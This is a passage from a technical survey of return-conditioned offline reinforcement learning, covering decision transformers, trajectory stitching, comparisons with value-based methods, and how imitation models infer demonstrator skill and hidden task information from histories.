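Luck plays no part when the environment is deterministic, but the model still needs examples of the target return. The left-biased robot can earn 18 only by moving right three times and then staying put for 17 steps. It makes each of these moves 5% of the time, so the whole sequence has a probability of $0.05^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$, and no real dataset would contain it. The dataset contains every move many times, so its action coverage is adequate, but its return coverage is practically zero.

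The problem grows quickly with the length of the episode. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' deterministic environment with two first moves, a return above $H/2$ is possible only after the better move, so asking for such a return would select that move. However, the behaviour policy achieves one with a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$. The dataset would need on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes to include one, or ten billion for a 20-step task.

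The environment has only four states with two actions each, so a few hundred episodes would normally include every action in every state. A value-based method, which learns action values and uses them to choose actions, can work out the best policy from individual steps. A return-conditioned model learns from the total returns of whole episodes, so it needs data from an episode in which everything goes right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find the same weakness when they allow for limited data and imperfect training. Their bound on the resulting loss of return contains the factor $1/\alpha$ even when nothing is random, so a small error in fitting the data can have a large effect on behaviour if the target return is rare.

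They tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane with a goal region at the centre. The behaviour policy was a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and each dataset held 100 trajectories of 400 steps. They combined this walk with three reward designs:

| Reward design | Rule | Result for return-conditioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 in the goal region, fading with distance outside it | Good, though below the best value-based method |
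| Sparse | 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere | Poor |
| "Ring of fire" | 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | No positive returns |

The six algorithms were plain cloning, cloning of the best trajectories, two value-based methods (TD3+BC and IQL), the decision transformer, and RvS, a return-conditioned model built on a small feedforward network. The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more reward in the ring than it gains in the goal. As a result, almost no trajectory has a positive return, even though some pass through the goal. The behaviour policy is the same under all three designs, so the results change because of the rewards and the returns they produce, not because the data contain different actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six target returns for the decision transformer, from 0 to 300, and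 none worked well.

TD3+BC, a value-based method, sometimes trained unstably even with the dense reward, because the random walks left parts of the plane unexplored.

### Targets above anything in the data

If a user asks for an expert's return when no recorded trajectory comes close to it, the network must extrapolate, and the result depends on its design and training. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) gradually raised the target return for RvS and the decision transformer on Walker2d. With the medium-replay data, the return RvS achieved rose until the target was near the best return in the data, then dropped sharply. The decision transformer's return stayed level.

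That stability may arise because the decision transformer ignores the requested return, since its attention layers can give the return-to-go token almost no weight. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by merging each return-to-go with its state into a single token, so that the network could no longer ignore it. The altered model followed the target closely, and its performance deteriorated once the target left the range of the data. Level performance at targets above the best recorded return is therefore weak evidence that a decision transformer can do better than its data.

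Nguyen and colleagues repair RvS by taking the top 5% of trajectories, raising their return labels at random to at least the best return in the data, and training the network to predict the same actions under the inflated labels. They also give high-return trajectories more weight. With an expert's return as the target, RvS had scored −0.4 on HalfCheetah medium-replay, slightly worse than random actions, and the repair raised this to 40.4. The average RvS score over nine D4RL datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5, compared with 80.6 for CQL. From the inflated labels, the network learns to respond to an unattainable target with the best recorded behaviour, which prevents a collapse in performance but gives no information about better actions. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether a model can be made to keep improving as the target rises beyond the returns in the data.

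The best recorded return is not always the best target. In the Walker2d tests, it worked best for RvS on two datasets, but 80% of it worked better on the third. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an unknown target return as a significant tuning burden. Tuning normally means running the model in the real environment, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

Later results are mixed. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) reports that, in a single-state test, the decision transformer had limited ability to find better actions than the recorded ones, and concludes that finding them requires an action-value function. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) finds that return targets above the data maximum generally worked better on D4RL. Its model is a world model, which predicts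 what will happen next instead of imitating actions, so the result does not show that a return-conditioned policy would also benefit.

### Comparisons with value-based methods

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran their six algorithms on D4RL, and value-based methods won on most of the datasets. The gap was widest in AntMaze, where the behaviour policy was highly random and good performance requires stitching. The maze is deterministic, so luck cannot explain that result.

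The exception was a task in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The human dataset has only 25 trajectories, but they are high quality, and the decision transformer scored best on it. TD3+BC was very unstable with so little data. IQL roughly matched RvS, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer's access to earlier steps may explain its lead. On the expert version of the same task, which has 5,000 trajectories, the value-based methods recovered. These comparisons use three training runs per method and report each method's best setting, including the best target return for the return-conditioned models, so they are somewhat more favourable to those models than a purely offline test would be.

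The pen result illustrates the main argument for return conditioning, which is that it trains by ordinary supervised learning, with fixed correct answers. A value-based method trains on answers that depend partly on its own current estimates, so one overestimate can spread to many other estimates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider return conditioning an excellent practical choice when the recorded behaviour is good, high returns are common and the environment has little randomness.

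Sparse rewards also favour asking for a high return. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) moved all the reward in nine D4RL datasets to the last step of each trajectory. The decision transformer averaged 75.4, while CQL averaged 40.8 and plain cloning 38.7. Moving the reward doesn't change a trajectory's total return, so the label at the first step stays the same, but a value-based method such as CQL has to carry information from the final reward back through as many as 1,000 steps. With the original rewards, CQL beats the decision transformer on these datasets, according to an earlier study that Omori and colleagues cite.

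They nevertheless conclude against the decision transformer, because cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories averaged 78.2 with a smaller network. The difference of about three points is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is safer to call the two methods equal. Even so, much of the benefit of the target return in this setting may come from labelling which trajectories were good.

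*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tests return conditioning in a simulated shop with random demand. The shop has 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods in which to sell them and ten possible prices. The data are 500 episodes from a sensible but noisy pricing rule. RvS earned 97.0% of the best possible return, plain cloning 96.8%, the decision transformer 96.3% and CQL 92.6%. Rawat describes the decision transformer as slightly better than cloning, but the reported returns show it was slightly worse. Return conditioning worked well despite the random demand, but copying the pricing rule was already close to optimal, so asking for a high return could improve little on it.

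Rawat then made 90% of the pricing decisions uniformly random. Plain cloning still earned at least 95% of the best possible return, because it recovered the most common price in each situation, which was still the sensible one. CQL stayed near 92%. The decision transformer and RvS both fell to 86%, so asking for a high return was worse than not asking. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of data to support the high target. Luck may also have contributed, since a high return is more likely to reflect unusually strong demand when prices are mostly random. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

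## Combining the good parts of different trajectories

A behaviour policy can take every good action at some point and still never complete a good episode. If one trajectory begins well but ends badly, and another does the reverse, stitching the good beginning to the good ending would give better behaviour than any single trajectory in the data. Return-conditioned models are bad at stitching because a return-to-go label is the outcome of one particular trajectory, including any mistakes the behaviour policy made later on. This weakness probably explains much of their poor performance in AntMaze.

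### Two trajectories that each get one step right

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a deterministic example small enough to work through by hand. An episode has two steps. At each step the agent can take a good action, which earns 1, or a bad action, which earns 0, and both actions lead to the same next state. The best possible return is therefore 2. The dataset holds two trajectories:

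| | Start state | Middle state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | Bad action, return-to-go 1 | Good action, return-to-go 1 | 1 |
| Second trajectory | Good action, return-to-go 1 | Bad action, return-to-go 0 | 1 |

Both actions appear in both states, so action coverage is complete. Suppose the user asks for a return of 1, the best in the data. At the start, both recorded actions have the label 1, so the model picks each half the time. If it picks the good action, it earns 1 and the program lowers the target to 0. In the middle state, only the bad action has the label 0, so the model takes it. If the model picks the bad action first, the target stays at 1 and the model then takes the good action. Either way, the model reproduces one of the recordings and gets a return of 1.

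Conditioning on a return-to-go of 2 takes the model outside its data. Zhou and colleagues assume the model then blends what it learned for the labels it has seen in that state. The only label at the start is 1, so the good action still has a probability of one half. The good action should have a higher label than the bad one, but it is also labelled 1 because the return-to-go includes the loss from the second trajectory's poor next step.

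Since the labels at the start are tied, the model picks each of the two actions as often as the behaviour policy did. If 99 of every 100 recordings followed the first trajectory, the model would begin with the bad action 99% of the time.

More training would not help. In another construction by Zhou and colleagues, two environments with different rewards produce identical collections of states, actions and returns-to-go, but the best first action differs between them. A model that sees only the current state and label must therefore choose the wrong first action at least half the time in one of the two environments.

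### How a Bellman backup passes value between trajectories

Value-based methods score a step by the best that could follow it, instead of by what did follow it. Their standard tool is the Bellman backup, an update from the dynamic programming that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. In a deterministic environment it is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. In a random environment, the last term becomes an average over the possible next states.

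The calculation works backwards from the middle state, where the good action is worth 1 and the bad action 0. At the start, the good action is worth $1+1=2$ and the bad action $0+1=1$. An agent that picks the higher-valued action each time takes the good action twice and earns 2. The middle state's value of 1 comes from the first trajectory, and the backup passes it to the first action of the second trajectory because both trajectories went through that state.

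The calculation does not depend on how often each action appears. With exact values, the answer is the same even if 99 of 100 recordings follow the first trajectory. The behaviour policy only needs to have tried the good action in each state.

A backup also works on single steps, whereas computing a return label requires the rest of the episode. In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut trajectories into chunks and found that the decision transformer's performance fell sharply.

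But value learning is harder to get right. In a simulated body, two trajectories seldom pass through exactly the same state, so a network has to generalise between similar states. The network must also be able to represent the result of every backup, a requirement known as Bellman completeness. Zhou and colleagues stress that a larger network does not guarantee Bellman completeness. They construct a family of tasks in which a return-conditioned network needs only 16 hidden units, while a Q-network needs a number that grows with the number of states. However, the data for these tasks include optimal trajectories, so no stitching is necessary.

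Researchers have therefore tried to add stitching to return-conditioned models while keeping most of the supervised training. They have changed the labels, the length of history the model reads, the target at test time, or the data. (Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, also list designs based on waypoints and on hierarchies.)

### Labels that look beyond one trajectory

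The Q-learning decision transformer (QDT) first runs the value-based method CQL on the data. As Gao and colleagues describe it, QDT then labels each step with its recorded return-to-go or CQL's estimate of the state's value, whichever is higher. The label for a step that came before a mistake can thus reflect the return that was still possible at that point.

Gao and colleagues' advantage-conditioned transformer (ACT) replaces the return with an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Separate networks learn the values by Bellman backups on recorded steps, and a transformer then learns to predict the recorded action from the history and the advantage.

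Conditioning on advantages solves the two-step example even if the values are those of the behaviour policy, computed without a maximum over actions. When the two trajectories are equally common, the middle state is worth 0.5 on average. The good first action is then worth 1.5 and the bad one 0.5, so their advantages are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. The good and bad actions in the middle state have the same advantages. Conditioning on $+0.5$ therefore selects the good action both times and gives a return of 2.

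At test time, ACT needs a target advantage for each state. A further network predicts one using expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If $u$ is the observed value minus the prediction, the loss is

$$L_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,u^2 & u \ge 0\\ (1-\alpha)\,u^2 & u<0\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the best prediction is the ordinary average, and it approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Gao and colleagues use 0.98.

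QDT and ACT both reintroduce value learning, but ACT scores much higher. On the six D4RL medium and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the scores that Gao and colleagues report average about 66 for ACT, 59 for the decision transformer and 45 for QDT. QDT's relabelling appears to have lowered performance on these tasks. Gao and colleagues point out that QDT's value estimates rely partly on actions outside the dataset, which can make them inaccurate. IQL, a value-based method with no transformer, averages about 67, so ACT's sequence model gave it no overall advantage over IQL on these six datasets. ACT did have an overall advantage on the three medium-expert datasets.

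ACT can also mix one-step backups with longer stretches of recorded reward. At one extreme, its label is the full recorded return minus the state's value. This label ranks actions as a return-to-go does, so ACT can no longer stitch trajectories together. Gao and colleagues used this extreme when they moved all the reward to the end of each episode. ACT then averaged 81.7 over four datasets, well above IQL's 62.7 but below the decision transformer's 88.0. Omori and colleagues also found that the decision transformer outperformed value-based learning when rewards were delayed.

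### Forgetting a bad start

A decision transformer also conditions on earlier steps, which is a further obstacle to stitching. In the two-step data, a bad action always follows a good one, and the model can learn this pattern and repeat it.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) lets the model drop part of its history at test time. For each of several history lengths, the network estimates the highest return that followed such a history in the data, using expectile regression with $\alpha = 0.99$. The model then predicts the action using the history length with the highest estimate.

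After a good first action in the example, the full history matches only the second trajectory, which has no further reward. The middle state alone matches both trajectories, and the better one has a reward of 1 from there. The model therefore drops the first step from its history and takes the good action. At the start there is no earlier step to drop, so the tie remains and the average return is 1.5.

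If the estimates were exact, a longer history could at best tie with a shorter one, because every trajectory that matches the longer history also matches the shorter one. In practice, the chosen length therefore depends partly on estimation error.

Choosing the history length helped in experiments. Over eight datasets, Wu and colleagues' model averaged 71.3 with a variable history, 63.5 with a fixed history of 20 steps and 60.5 with a fixed history of five. The model was otherwise the same, so this is better evidence than their comparison with the decision transformer, in which the average over six datasets rose from 52.5 to 63.4. About nine tenths of that rise came from Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay, and the Hopper gain depends heavily on the baseline. On Hopper medium-replay, the elastic model scored 89.0, compared with 61.9 for the decision transformer as reported by Wu and colleagues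 and 75.8 for Gao and colleagues' own version.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from stitching. Wu and colleagues found that the model gained most on medium-replay data, even though stitching was less frequent there than on medium data. They suggest that the model also benefits there from not following poor trajectories.

### Asking for the best return seen from each state

The usual rule for updating the target also makes it harder to combine good parts of different trajectories. After a good first action in the example, the program lowers the target to 0, although the data show that a return of 1 is still available from the middle state. Reinformer, a variant of the decision transformer, instead uses expectile regression to predict a high target at each step. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory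 of this idea in a method called reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning.

Their target is the highest return-to-go that any trajectory possible under the behaviour policy achieves from state $s$ at step $h$:

$$f^\star(s,h) = \max_{\tau:\, s_h = s} g_h(\tau)$$

Here $g_h(\tau)$ is the return-to-go of trajectory $\tau$ at step $h$. The model is trained as before, on the original labels. At test time it receives $f^\star(s,h)$ at every step, with no subtraction of the rewards already earned. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as one that follows any target with the usual subtraction.

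The argument is short when the environment is deterministic. The trajectory that set the target at step $h$ also passes through the next state, with the rest of its return still to come. The best return from the next state is therefore at least that remainder:

$$r_h + f^\star(s_{h+1},h+1) \;\ge\; f^\star(s_h,h)$$

Adding these inequalities over the episode shows that the total reward is at least $f^\star(s_1,1)$, the best return in the data from that starting state. With a target that follows the subtraction rule, the total reward cannot exceed this return.

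In the two-step example, the method raises the average return from 1 to 1.5. It corrects the middle state, where the two actions have different labels, but not the start, where both labels are 1. The method still chooses between tied actions as the behaviour policy did, so if 99 of 100 recordings follow the first trajectory, the average return is only 1.01. The bias therefore remains wherever the labels don't separate good actions from bad ones.

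Liu and colleagues remove the tie by relabelling the data backwards from the last step:

$$\tilde g_h \leftarrow r_h + \max\{f^\star(s_{h+1},h+1),\; \tilde g_{h+1}\}$$

After one pass, the good first action has the label $1+1=2$ and the bad one still has 1, so the model can take the good action twice. Each new pass uses the best labels from the previous pass. In a deterministic environment with $H$ steps, $H-1$ passes are enough to earn as much as any policy restricted to actions the behaviour policy takes. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses only returns already shown to be achievable. Like a Bellman backup, though, each pass credits a step with the best known continuation from the next state, so the method achieves full stitching by reintroducing value learning.

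Without relabelling, each target must still come from the ending of a single trajectory, so the model cannot reach a good ending that is too rare to appear in the data, as happened with the left-biased robot. Liu and colleagues' bound for limited data therefore contains the factor $1/\tilde c$, where $\tilde c$ is the lowest probability, over the relevant states, that the behaviour policy achieves the best return from that state.

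### Estimating the target, and what it gains

With continuous states, the program cannot look up the best return recorded from the current state, so a network has to estimate it. Expectile regression can produce a return that no trajectory achieved. Suppose 1% of the trajectories from a state earn 1 and the rest earn 0. With $\alpha = 0.99$, each success gets 99 times the weight of a failure, but failures are 99 times as common, so the estimate is 0.5. If 10% succeed, the estimate is 0.92.

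Liu and colleagues therefore also test quantile regression, which penalises the absolute error instead of its square and can recover the best return exactly in their deterministic setting. Their theorem requires $\alpha$ to exceed $1-\tilde c/2$, so rarer good returns need a higher $\alpha$. They confirmed this in a maze where an agent from one starting point had to join another trajectory's route to the goal. When that route made up 10% of the data, both kinds of regression succeeded at $\alpha = 0.95$ and failed at 0.85. When it made up only 1%, they succeeded at 0.99 and failed at 0.90. The user chooses $\alpha$ instead of a target return, and the right value depends on how rare good returns are.

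Liu and colleagues added their target to RvS, the return-conditioned model without a transformer, and tested it on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The average score was 65.3 with expectile regression and 66.9 with quantile regression. With a fixed target, RvS averaged 54.5, 58.2 or 55.9, depending on which of three targets they used. Much of this difference probably comes from choosing a suitable target, not from stitching, because RvS averages 65.2 in their results if one takes the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset. Avoiding that tuning is useful, but it is a different benefit from stitching. With a decision transformer in place of RvS, the new target raised the average from 74.7 to about 76.5.

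AntMaze is a better test of stitching. Liu and colleagues also combined their target with the training method of QT, a decision transformer variant that uses learned action values. The scores below come from their paper, with quantile regression for their own methods:

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze, diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| RvS, best of three fixed targets | 60.2 | 0.2 |
| RvS, best observed return as target | 64.8 | 0.5 |
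| Decision transformer | 59.2 | 0 |
| Decision transformer, best observed return as target | 71.4 | 3.4 |
| The same target with action values in training | 97.4 | 48.4 |
| QT | 96.7 | 59.3 |

In the medium maze, using a better target alone achieves almost nothing, while using action values brings the score to about 50. This is strong evidence that the best observed return cannot replace value learning when success requires a lot of stitching.

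### When the best return was lucky

Choosing the best observed return also favours actions that did well by luck. In the earlier choice between a certain return of 0.9 and a gamble that could return 1, the best observed return is 1, so the reinforced method always gambles, whereas a fixed target of 0.9 would select the safe action. The guarantee that the method does at least as well as ordinary targets therefore doesn't hold in random environments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can then be arbitrarily far from optimal and leave the problem open. The elastic model has the same weakness because it also estimates a maximum over recorded returns.

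ACT can avoid choosing the gamble because an action value averages over outcomes. The gamble has a value of 0.1 and the safe action 0.9, so the safe action has the higher advantage. In the version of 2048 that rewards a 128 tile, ACT eventually succeeded every time, while the decision transformer converged to a worse policy. ACT also did better than the decision transformer and QDT when Gao and colleagues added random noise to the actions in the locomotion tasks.

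This protection depends on the expectile ACT uses to learn its state values. An expectile above 0.5 moves the values towards the best recorded action, but in a random environment it also gives extra weight to lucky next states. Gao and colleagues kept it at 0.5 for their random tasks, so the values were plain averages.

### Creating the missing trajectories

If no trajectory in the dataset combines the good parts of others, a program can try to generate one that does. Zhou and colleagues do this without Bellman backups. They train one model of the environment and another of the behaviour policy, then use both to simulate complete episodes. They keep the episodes whose predicted return exceeds the highest return in the dataset and train a return-conditioned model on those.

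In the two-step example, the cloned behaviour policy takes the good action half the time in each state, so a quarter of the simulated episodes earn 2. The clone can stitch together good actions from different trajectories because it chooses each action based only on the current state. But the behaviour policy still determines how often a good combination appears. For the left-biased robot, a perfect 20-step episode is as rare in simulation as in the original data.

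Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a maze where half the trajectories took a detour to the goal and the other half took the first part of the direct route. The best return in the data was 71.8. Their method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for the decision transformer and 34.8 for CQL. On three simulated robot-arm tasks that required joining two phases, it succeeded 48%, 51% and 68% of the time, while the decision transformer never succeeded. The gain on the third task was small, since plain cloning with the same kind of behaviour model succeeded 61% of the time. The method also depends on accurate simulation. When they replaced the environment model with a simpler network on the first task, success fell to zero. They leave random environments as an open problem, where keeping only the highest predicted returns would again favour lucky episodes.

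In *ASTRO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate connections between recorded segments instead of relying on a simulated policy to find them. Their program looks for a target state a suitable number of steps away, plans actions to reach it and checks the plan against a learned model of the environment. It measures distance in steps because two points on either side of a wall may be close in space but many steps apart. On four hard locomotion tasks, the original data gave an average score of 18.6. Adding connections raised this to 36.8 when the program chose targets by steps, and to 25.9 when it used ordinary distance. The policies in these tests came from value-based methods, which can already stitch, so the results show that extra connections help backups to spread value. They do not show that the connections would be enough for a return-conditioned model.

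*Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) applies the idea to imitation from camera images on real robots. One network proposes a short sequence of actions to connect two recorded observations, and another predicts whether those actions will reach the target. For successful demonstrations, the program keeps a connection only if it shortens the remaining route to success. It can also connect failed attempts to successful ones. The final policy trains on the new actions and the original demonstrations, without using action values.

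The baseline policies failed mainly by repeating inefficient motions from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding a sleeve. The added connections raised success over the strongest baseline by 24 percentage points in folding a sweater and 18 points in loading a dish rack. On a simulated transport task, training on the same number of connections without the feasibility check cut success from 53.2% to 20.4%. In three simulated tasks, 22% to 39% of the connections that passed the check still ended more than 5 cm from their target. The method gained at most four points when the original demonstrations were already nearly optimal.

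## What a model infers from a history: the task and the behaviour policy

A history of actions and rewards contains information about the task and about the skill of whoever chose the actions. A model trained to predict recorded actions uses both. If the history looks like a weak demonstrator's, the best prediction is that the next action will also be weak.

### Inferring who is acting

Suppose half the trajectories in a dataset come from an expert who picks the good action 90% of the time, and half from a novice who picks it 10% of the time. Nothing in the data identifies the demonstrator. Before any action, the best prediction is that the first will be good with probability 0.5. After one good action, the probability that the demonstrator is the expert rises to 0.9, so the next action is good with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After one bad action, the probability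 of a good next action is 0.18. After two good actions it is 0.89, and after one of each it returns to 0.5.

The same calculation applies to any dataset that pools several tasks and demonstrators. Let $z$ stand for whatever the model cannot see about the task, such as the position of the goal. The prediction that minimises the cloning loss averages over every combination of task and behaviour policy that could have produced the history $h$:

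$$P(a \mid s,h) = \sum_{z,\beta} P(z,\beta \mid h)\,\beta(a \mid s,z)$$

$$P(z,\beta \mid h) \;\propto\; P(z,\beta)\prod_i \beta(a_i \mid s_i,z)\,P(r_i,s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,z)$$

The behaviour policy appears in both lines. In the first, it supplies the actions that the model averages. In the second, it affects the weights, because a demonstrator's choices are evidence about their skill and what they know about the task.

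At test time, the history consists of the model's own actions. In the example, the first action is good half the time. If it is bad, the probability of a good second action drops to 0.18, although the task has not changed. A model that always takes the most probable action would never take a good one again. A model that samples its actions can recover, but after a bad first action 90% of its runs settle at the novice's rate of good actions.

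Early good actions likewise make later good actions more likely. Over many runs, half end up like the expert's and half like the novice's, so the average rate of good actions stays at 0.5, as it would if the model ignored its own actions. The low average therefore comes from the mixture of demonstrators, while the inference makes mistakes cluster in certain runs. This clustering can help in a task that requires ten good actions in a row, where the model succeeds about 17% of the time, compared with 0.1% if it chose each action independently.

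Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found evidence of this kind of inference in a small language model trained to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. When each game began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a vector associated with high skill to the activations raised the win rate to 43.2%, though the same vector added less than three percentage points in normal games. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts the moves of weak players after random moves. The vector's effect supports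 this explanation for part of the drop, and the unfamiliar positions may account for the rest.

A model that imitates a weak player can still contain the knowledge needed for better play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess transformer that receives the players' ratings as an input instead of having to infer them. They selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. Linear classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts in its activations with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy barely changed with the rating, so the blunders did not come from a loss of the chess knowledge measured. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. The selection of positions favours this result, since Maia-2 already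 found all of these moves at its highest rating.

### Actions as evidence about a hidden task

A model's inferences from its own actions do more damage when the demonstrator knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The recordings show the expert's choice and the result, which is always the prize, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them opens each box with probability 0.5, then predicts with certainty that the box it opened contains the prize.

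Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They avoid it by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which carries no information about why anyone would have chosen it. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(z \mid a,o) \propto P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z,a)$$

$$P(z \mid do(a),o) \propto P(z)\,P(o \mid z,a)$$

The second line lacks the factor $P(a \mid z)$, the expert's probability of taking the action, but the model still learns from what happens after its action.

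If a model treats its own action as the expert's, that mistake can outweigh direct evidence from the reward. Ortega and colleagues simulate a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms. The best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls an arm at random and gets nothing. That result is three times as likely if the arm is not the best one, but the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. If the model treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that this arm is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 despite the failure. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With ordinary conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of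 the three runs. With interventions, it found the best arm in all three.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar five-armed problem for 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert made mistakes and how noisy the feedback was. An imitator that treated its own pulls as the expert's eventually did as well as the expert under some settings, but under others it repeated its first arm indefinitely and was right only one time in five. The boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. Each pull of a wrong arm adds evidence for that arm and the feedback removes some, so the long-run result depends on which effect is larger on average. Imitation worked over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes, since a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence about the best arm.

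More history can therefore make a clone perform worse. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two simulated running tasks in which the expert could see the target speed and the learner had to infer it or wait for it. Giving the clone the last five steps of history lowered its return. A learner trained on its own attempts, with the expert supplying the correct action at each step, did not decline sharply when given the same history.

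Ortega and colleagues propose a similar correction. During training, the model picks an action, which stays in the history, and the expert then gives the action it would have taken at that point. The loss applies to the expert's action. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* describes another solution to the problem of hidden information, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the demonstrations.

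A fixed dataset cannot provide the expert's response to a new action, because once the model departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording may begin with the model's action, but it may come from a task with a different value of $z$. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, and that offline training needs assumptions about the hidden variable to solve it. The problem is negligible when the observations identify the task, because the actions then add no evidence about it.

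Treating actions as interventions corrects the weights in the average, but the model still averages the demonstrators' actions. Even when it is certain which of the five arms is best, it pulls that arm only 60% of the time, as the expert did. It therefore wins 55% of the time, whereas always pulling the best arm would win 75%.

### Expecting the demonstrator's later mistakes

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a related fault involving future actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. If the recorded players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if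 it started with a diamond, it would always choose two more diamonds and win.

Adding a few skilled players to the data does not solve the problem. Suppose a tenth of the recorded players always choose three diamonds and the rest still choose at random. Most players who start with a diamond are still random players, and a model conditioned on winning still starts with a heart 51% of the time. A larger network would not change this.

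Retraining the model on its own games and again conditioning on winning does change how it plays. In the original version with only random players, the odds of starting with a diamond are 1 to 2 at first and double with each round of retraining. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in finite tasks that end in success or failure, if the first policy gives every action some probability. They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, in a format based on the decision transformer, and conditioned it on winning. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5.

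Retraining cannot supply information that only the expert had. In another experiment, the recorded experts knew a combination lock's full code, part of which changed from game to game. Retraining reduced a measure of the model's false confidence that it had opened the lock, from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model opened the lock only 17% of the time, up from 16%. Retraining also requires new interaction, so it can't be done in purely offline training.

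### Predicting the best action from any context

The decision-pretrained transformer takes the behaviour policy out of the training target. For each training example, Lee and colleagues draw a task $z$, collect a dataset $D$ from it by any method, and choose a query state $s$. The label $a^\star$ is the best action in that state for that task, whatever the actions in $D$ were. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} \log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s, D_j)$$

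where $M_\theta$ is the model and $D_j$ is the first $j$ steps of the dataset. The prediction that minimises this loss is

$$P(a^\star \mid s,D) = \sum_z P(z \mid D)\,\pi^\star_z(a^\star \mid s)$$

where $\pi^\star_z$ is the optimal policy for task $z$. The model now averages optimal actions instead of recorded ones. The behaviour policy can still affect the weights $P(z \mid D)$, but only if whoever chose the actions in $D$ knew something about the task that the dataset does not show. Otherwise, each recorded action has the same probability under every $z$, and that probability cancels, as it does when Ortega and colleagues treat actions as interventions. Lee and colleagues call such data "compliant". They prove that two compliant ways of collecting contexts lead to the same ideal model if they can produce the same datasets.

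In the dark room, the model should then not favour moving left just because the robot moved left 80% of the time in the context. If one of the robot's steps reached the goal, the model can go straight there. On new goals, Lee and colleagues' model averaged a return of 61.5 when given random contexts, whose own average return was 1.1, and it was nearly optimal when given expert contexts. Part of the difference is probably due to random contexts that never reach the goal, because the model cannot learn where a new goal is from the optimal labels used in training.

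The model can also explore better than the algorithm that collected its training data. In one bandit experiment, the rewards of different arms were linearly related, but the algorithm that collected the contexts did not use this relationship. The trained model learned to use it and did nearly as well as an algorithm designed to do so.

Contexts from demonstrators who know the task are not compliant, because how often an action appears is then evidence that it is good. Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model on contexts that included varying proportions of expert choices. It behaved like a cautious algorithm that discounts actions tried only a few times in the context. This helps when the test context also comes partly from an expert. If the context came from the left-biased robot, the model would favour "left" by the same inference. The context can therefore reintroduce behaviour-policy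 bias even when every training label is optimal. Moeini and colleagues note that methods pretrained with expert demonstrations often perform much worse when their test context contains suboptimal behaviour.

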